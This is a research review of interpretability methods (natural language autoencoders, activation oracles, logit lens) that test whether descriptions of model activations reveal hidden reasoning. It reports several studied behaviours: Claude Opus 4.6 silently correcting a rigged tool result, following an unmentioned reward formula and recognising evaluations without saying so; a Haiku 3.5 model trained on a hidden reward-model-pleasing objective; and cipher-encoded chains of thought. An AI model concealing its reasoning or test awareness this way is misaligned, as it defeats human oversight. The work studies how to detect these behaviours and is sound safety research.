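The Russian example comes from an investigation of early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, NLA descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. The descriptions led them to suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

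### Reconstruction and truth

The reconstruction loss scores a description as a whole, so a description can score well and still contain false claims. In one test, an NLA described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which the text did not name. A false claim like this can still help the reconstructor because it indicates that the text is about Korean dynastic history.

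Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. These differences appeared on average but not reliably for individual descriptions, so reconstruction quality is a poor test of whether a given sentence is true. During training, reconstruction improved while the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat.

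The two models could also develop a private code, in which odd phrasing or the order of the paragraphs carries information that a human reader would miss. Some early runs without the first training stage degenerated into garbled text while their reconstruction scores rose. The researchers looked for a code in the finished NLAs by shuffling the points in each description, paraphrasing them or translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly less accurate, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

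Even an accurate, readable description may omit the detail that matters. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. FVE is also averaged over all kinds of text, so a description that captures the topic and format can score well without identifying the number or name an answer depends on.

Claims about a text's theme are more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more often true than isolated ones. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check. They have no comparable way to check a claim about the model, such as "the model considers this a trick".

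For claims of that kind, they edited the descriptions and changed the model's activations to match. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", and the NLA description suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model along the difference:

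Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

The edit contained the word "mouse", so it may have just promoted that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a direction that increased odd answers more than a random direction did. The edited words were different from the output, which suggests that the description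 had captured a belief that the choice depended on. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

NLA descriptions can also suggest how a step came about. In one transcript, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without comment. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later drew on that result. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. A list containing "deception" and "491" would not have shown whether the model had planned to deceive, although here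 too much of the evidence came from when the words appeared.

### Looking for an internal chain of thought

A stricter test is to give a model a problem that needs several steps, forbid it from writing the steps down, and see whether a verbalizer recovers them. Researchers ran this test with publicly available NLAs for three open models (Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) and posted the results on a research forum.

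The researchers used about 900 school math competition problems. Each prompt contained ten worked examples of the format, followed by the problem repeated five times, and this repetition slightly improved the target model's performance. The model then had to answer immediately. The verbalizer described the activation at the last position before the answer, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description on seven questions, including whether the description predicted the answer, showed the method and intermediate values, formed a coherent line of reasoning, and revealed the mistake behind a wrong answer. The researchers took the median of five gradings because single gradings often differed on intermediate values and mistakes.

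Many of the problems were too hard for the models, so the clearest results come from the 123 easiest. Gemma and Llama each solved 45 of these.

| What the description contained | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, among others | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, clearly singled out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
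| At least a hint of relevant reasoning | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |
| At least a hint of the mistake | – | 6% | – | 3% |

One of the best descriptions came from a problem in which Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It contained the formula for a slope, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2. But most descriptions contained several candidate answers and fragments of unrelated mathematics. They were least informative about wrong answers, which are the ones an investigator would most want explained.

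Reconstruction was also too coarse to support claims about such details. The researchers took a problem about how many cans of soup a person can buy for a dollar and varied only the price. For all three NLAs, the average activation across the variants was closer to the originals than the reconstructions were. Gemma's descriptions still changed with the price, but Qwen's hardly did. Even across entirely different problems, Qwen's NLA did worse than a fixed average. Much of that error came from a constant bias, and after correcting for it, more than three quarters of the reconstructions were closer to the originals than the average was.

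More seriously, the verbalizer may recover the problem from the activation and make up the reasoning. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation descriptions from the problem statement, without any activations. A single imitation usually gave a worse reconstruction of the activation than the real description did, but the best of ten gave an equally good one. A low reconstruction loss therefore doesn't rule out that the reasoning was made up.

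The activation oracle they tested, built for Qwen3 8B, gave more direct evidence of invention. Given activations from the problem's tokens, it wrote fluent solutions that led to the right answer, and did so about as often when Qwen3 had got the problem badly wrong. In those cases, the solutions cannot describe how Qwen3 reached its answer. In another setting, Qwen3 correctly worked out that 128 students make 16 teams of eight, but the oracle described dividing 32 people into four groups. The graders still gave this description the highest mark for coherence.

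Steering produced one apparent success. Asked for the least n such that 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, Gemma answered 561 instead of 6. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561. When the researchers edited out this mistake and steered along the difference, the answer changed to 6. But across 65 promising problems, the problem's own edit corrected the answer in 11 cases, and an edit borrowed from a different problem did so in 10. Disturbing the activation was apparently enough to correct some answers, regardless of the edit's content. The reward experiment on Opus 4.6 controlled for this with a random direction, which is a weaker control than a borrowed edit.

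These failures do not show that all NLAs invent reasoning. The three models may do little multi-step reasoning in a single pass, or may reach an answer only in later layers. Anthropic's NLAs for its own, more capable models might do better, and the researchers would like to see whether they can beat the fixed average when only a number in the problem changes.

### Whose knowledge is in the description?

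Both the problem text and the verbalizer's own knowledge can contaminate a description. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines privileged information as information about a model that a person can get by inspecting its internal states but not by prompting it. The paper examines two methods that came before the oracles above. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an ordinary model without further training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which activation oracles build on, trains a model to answer questions about activations.

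Earlier studies tested these methods with factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to the same kind of model in plain text, without activations. If the benchmark required privileged information, removing the activations should have hurt performance. They then trained another model to rebuild the input text from activations, and answered the questions from the rebuilt text.

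To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, they made up people and gave them favourite foods, games and other attributes. They taught these facts only to the target in one experiment and only to the verbalizer in another. The figures below are for LIT on Llama-3.1-8B, and the ranges cover six kinds of question.

| Control | Result | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from the text, without activations | 64% on average, the same as LIT | The benchmark does not require activations |
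| Answer from text rebuilt from activations | 42–82%, compared with 41–84% for LIT | The activations contain enough of the text to answer from |
| Only the target knows the invented facts | 0% | The verbalizer did not recover knowledge it lacked |
| Only the verbalizer knows the invented facts | 12–45% | The verbalizer supplied knowledge that the target lacked |

The last row is the strongest evidence against treating a description as a report on the target. Some correct answers were probably lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the target had never learned the invented values, so even those guesses came from the verbalizer.

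Another version of the test used ordinary attributes, such as country of origin. When these fitted the people's names, LIT gave the correct country in 72% of cases. When the researchers shuffled the attributes and trained the target model on the shuffled facts, accuracy fell to 3%. LIT had apparently been inferring the country from the name.

Karvonen and colleagues answered part of this criticism. They invented 100 people with shuffled attributes, taught these facts to several targets, and questioned oracles that had not been trained on them. The open-model oracles were right in about 14% of cases, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right in 35%. In another test, developers had trained each target to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier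 interpretability method. In both tests, neither the prompt nor the oracle's training contained the facts, so the oracles must have got some of them from the target's activations. However, the low scores mean that an individual answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

In the Llama-3.3-70B experiment, an NLA named injected concepts that the model did not report, which likewise shows that a verbalizer can recover content from an activation. Neither this experiment nor the secret-word experiments tested whether a verbalizer can recover a sequence of reasoning. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), published six months after Karvonen and colleagues' paper, still treats the rebuilding of text as an obstacle to evaluating oracles. As partial remedies, it proposes better conversational training data, activations from several layers and positions at once, and text written by the target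 model itself.

### A cipher and a fine-tuned subject

Verbalizers are easier to judge when researchers already know what there is to find. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places in the alphabet, so that "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". Its final answers remained in English. The researchers could decode the cipher, so they had a correct version of the reasoning to compare against.

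This work applied the logit lens at every token, rather than using an NLA or an oracle. In the middle-to-late layers, most reliably around layer 58, the top-ranked word was often the English word the model was about to finish writing in cipher. The researchers removed repeated words from the resulting list and had a small language model turn the rest into a readable paragraph, which a larger model compared with the true reasoning. Keeping only the lens's high-confidence words improved the score considerably.

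Each of the 50 test questions asked for the capital of a US state where some famous person was born or died. One described that person only as the first American woman in space, so the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California. The method recovered much of the content of this reasoning. However, Fang and Marks did not alter the English words inside the model to see whether the written reasoning or the answer changed, so the test did not establish a cause. It also did not address purpose, because the recovered reasoning was judged only against what the model wrote, which may differ from what produced its answer. The paraphrasing model could fill gaps with its own knowledge, much as a verbalizer can. The cipher was also easy. Light training on translated text may have left the model's English representations almost intact, and a code that a model developed for itself might not map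 onto English at all.

The other case concerns the effects of fine-tuning. The Activation Difference Lens, developed in 2025, runs the same prompt through a model before and after fine-tuning and subtracts one set of activations from the other, so the difference should reflect the training. It then applies Patchscopes to the difference and steers the model along it, and an auditing agent uses the results to propose what the training was about. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the steering works best when it pushes the model close to incoherence, and finding the right strength takes about 100 trial outputs.

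They compared this technique with their oracle on six models they had trained to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. Half of the training data was ordinary conversation, which made the trace of the training harder to find. The oracle received the activation differences and a general request to describe the text. Both methods averaged 2 out of 5, the score for an agent that identified the subject, such as risky finance. A higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model. But most of these models behaved normally outside their subject, so there may have been little more to notice.

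Both methods therefore recovered content. The comparison with the original model also links that content causally to the fine-tuning, but it does not show that the difference between the models drives a particular piece of bad advice. A description such as "risky financial investments" also does not show whether the model recommends them or warns against them, or why.

### Evaluation awareness without a reference standard

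Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to measure how often Opus 4.6 recognises a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each reply and counted the reply as aware if any token's description referred to an evaluation. A model graded the descriptions and agreed with the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions they had graded by hand.

This measure flagged more than 5% of replies as showing evaluation awareness in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. It flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The measure rose when the researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged.

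These checks support reading more flags as more awareness, but they do not make the number of flags an accurate count, because the model's actual belief cannot be observed. In the blackmail evaluation, the NLA flagged fewer replies than the number that openly mentioned a test. Few of the 50 tokens came from the short passage where the model mentioned the test, and even descriptions of the tokens right next to such a passage did not mention an evaluation.

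The lack of a reference standard also makes it harder to compare the NLA with the J-lens or sparse autoencoder features. Someone has to decide in which transcripts the model was truly aware before scoring the tools. If NLA descriptions contribute to that decision, the other tools are partly scored on how well they agree with the NLA, and a tool that detects awareness the NLA missed loses points.

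### NLAs and sparse autoencoders in an automated audit

A hidden objective that developers trained into a model is a firmer standard. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an automated auditor, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to please supposedly biased reward models. The auditor could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. It succeeded if it found that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon.

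With the NLA, the auditor could succeed without access to the training data. Typically, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found a description of this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoder features did not reliably help in any condition. They identified particular habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found, and it did not help when the auditor could search only the pretraining data, where the invented documents about reward models were easy to find.

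The descriptions depended heavily on the layer. Those from an NLA trained just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from one trained two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases. An NLA also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to describe every token in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens.

The NLA linked the chocolate to the biases, which the J-lens did not do when Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" in a model with the same kind of objective. But the NLA had an advantage over the sparse autoencoder, because its verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation and its weights already held the contents of the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as a way of drawing out what the model knows, and for an auditor who only wants a lead, it hardly matters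 which copy the knowledge comes from. It does matter for the claim that the idea was active when the model added the chocolate. Li and colleagues' controls suggest testing this by giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 that has written a chocolate recipe. If the description still mentioned known biases of reward models, the explanation would be coming from the verbalizer.
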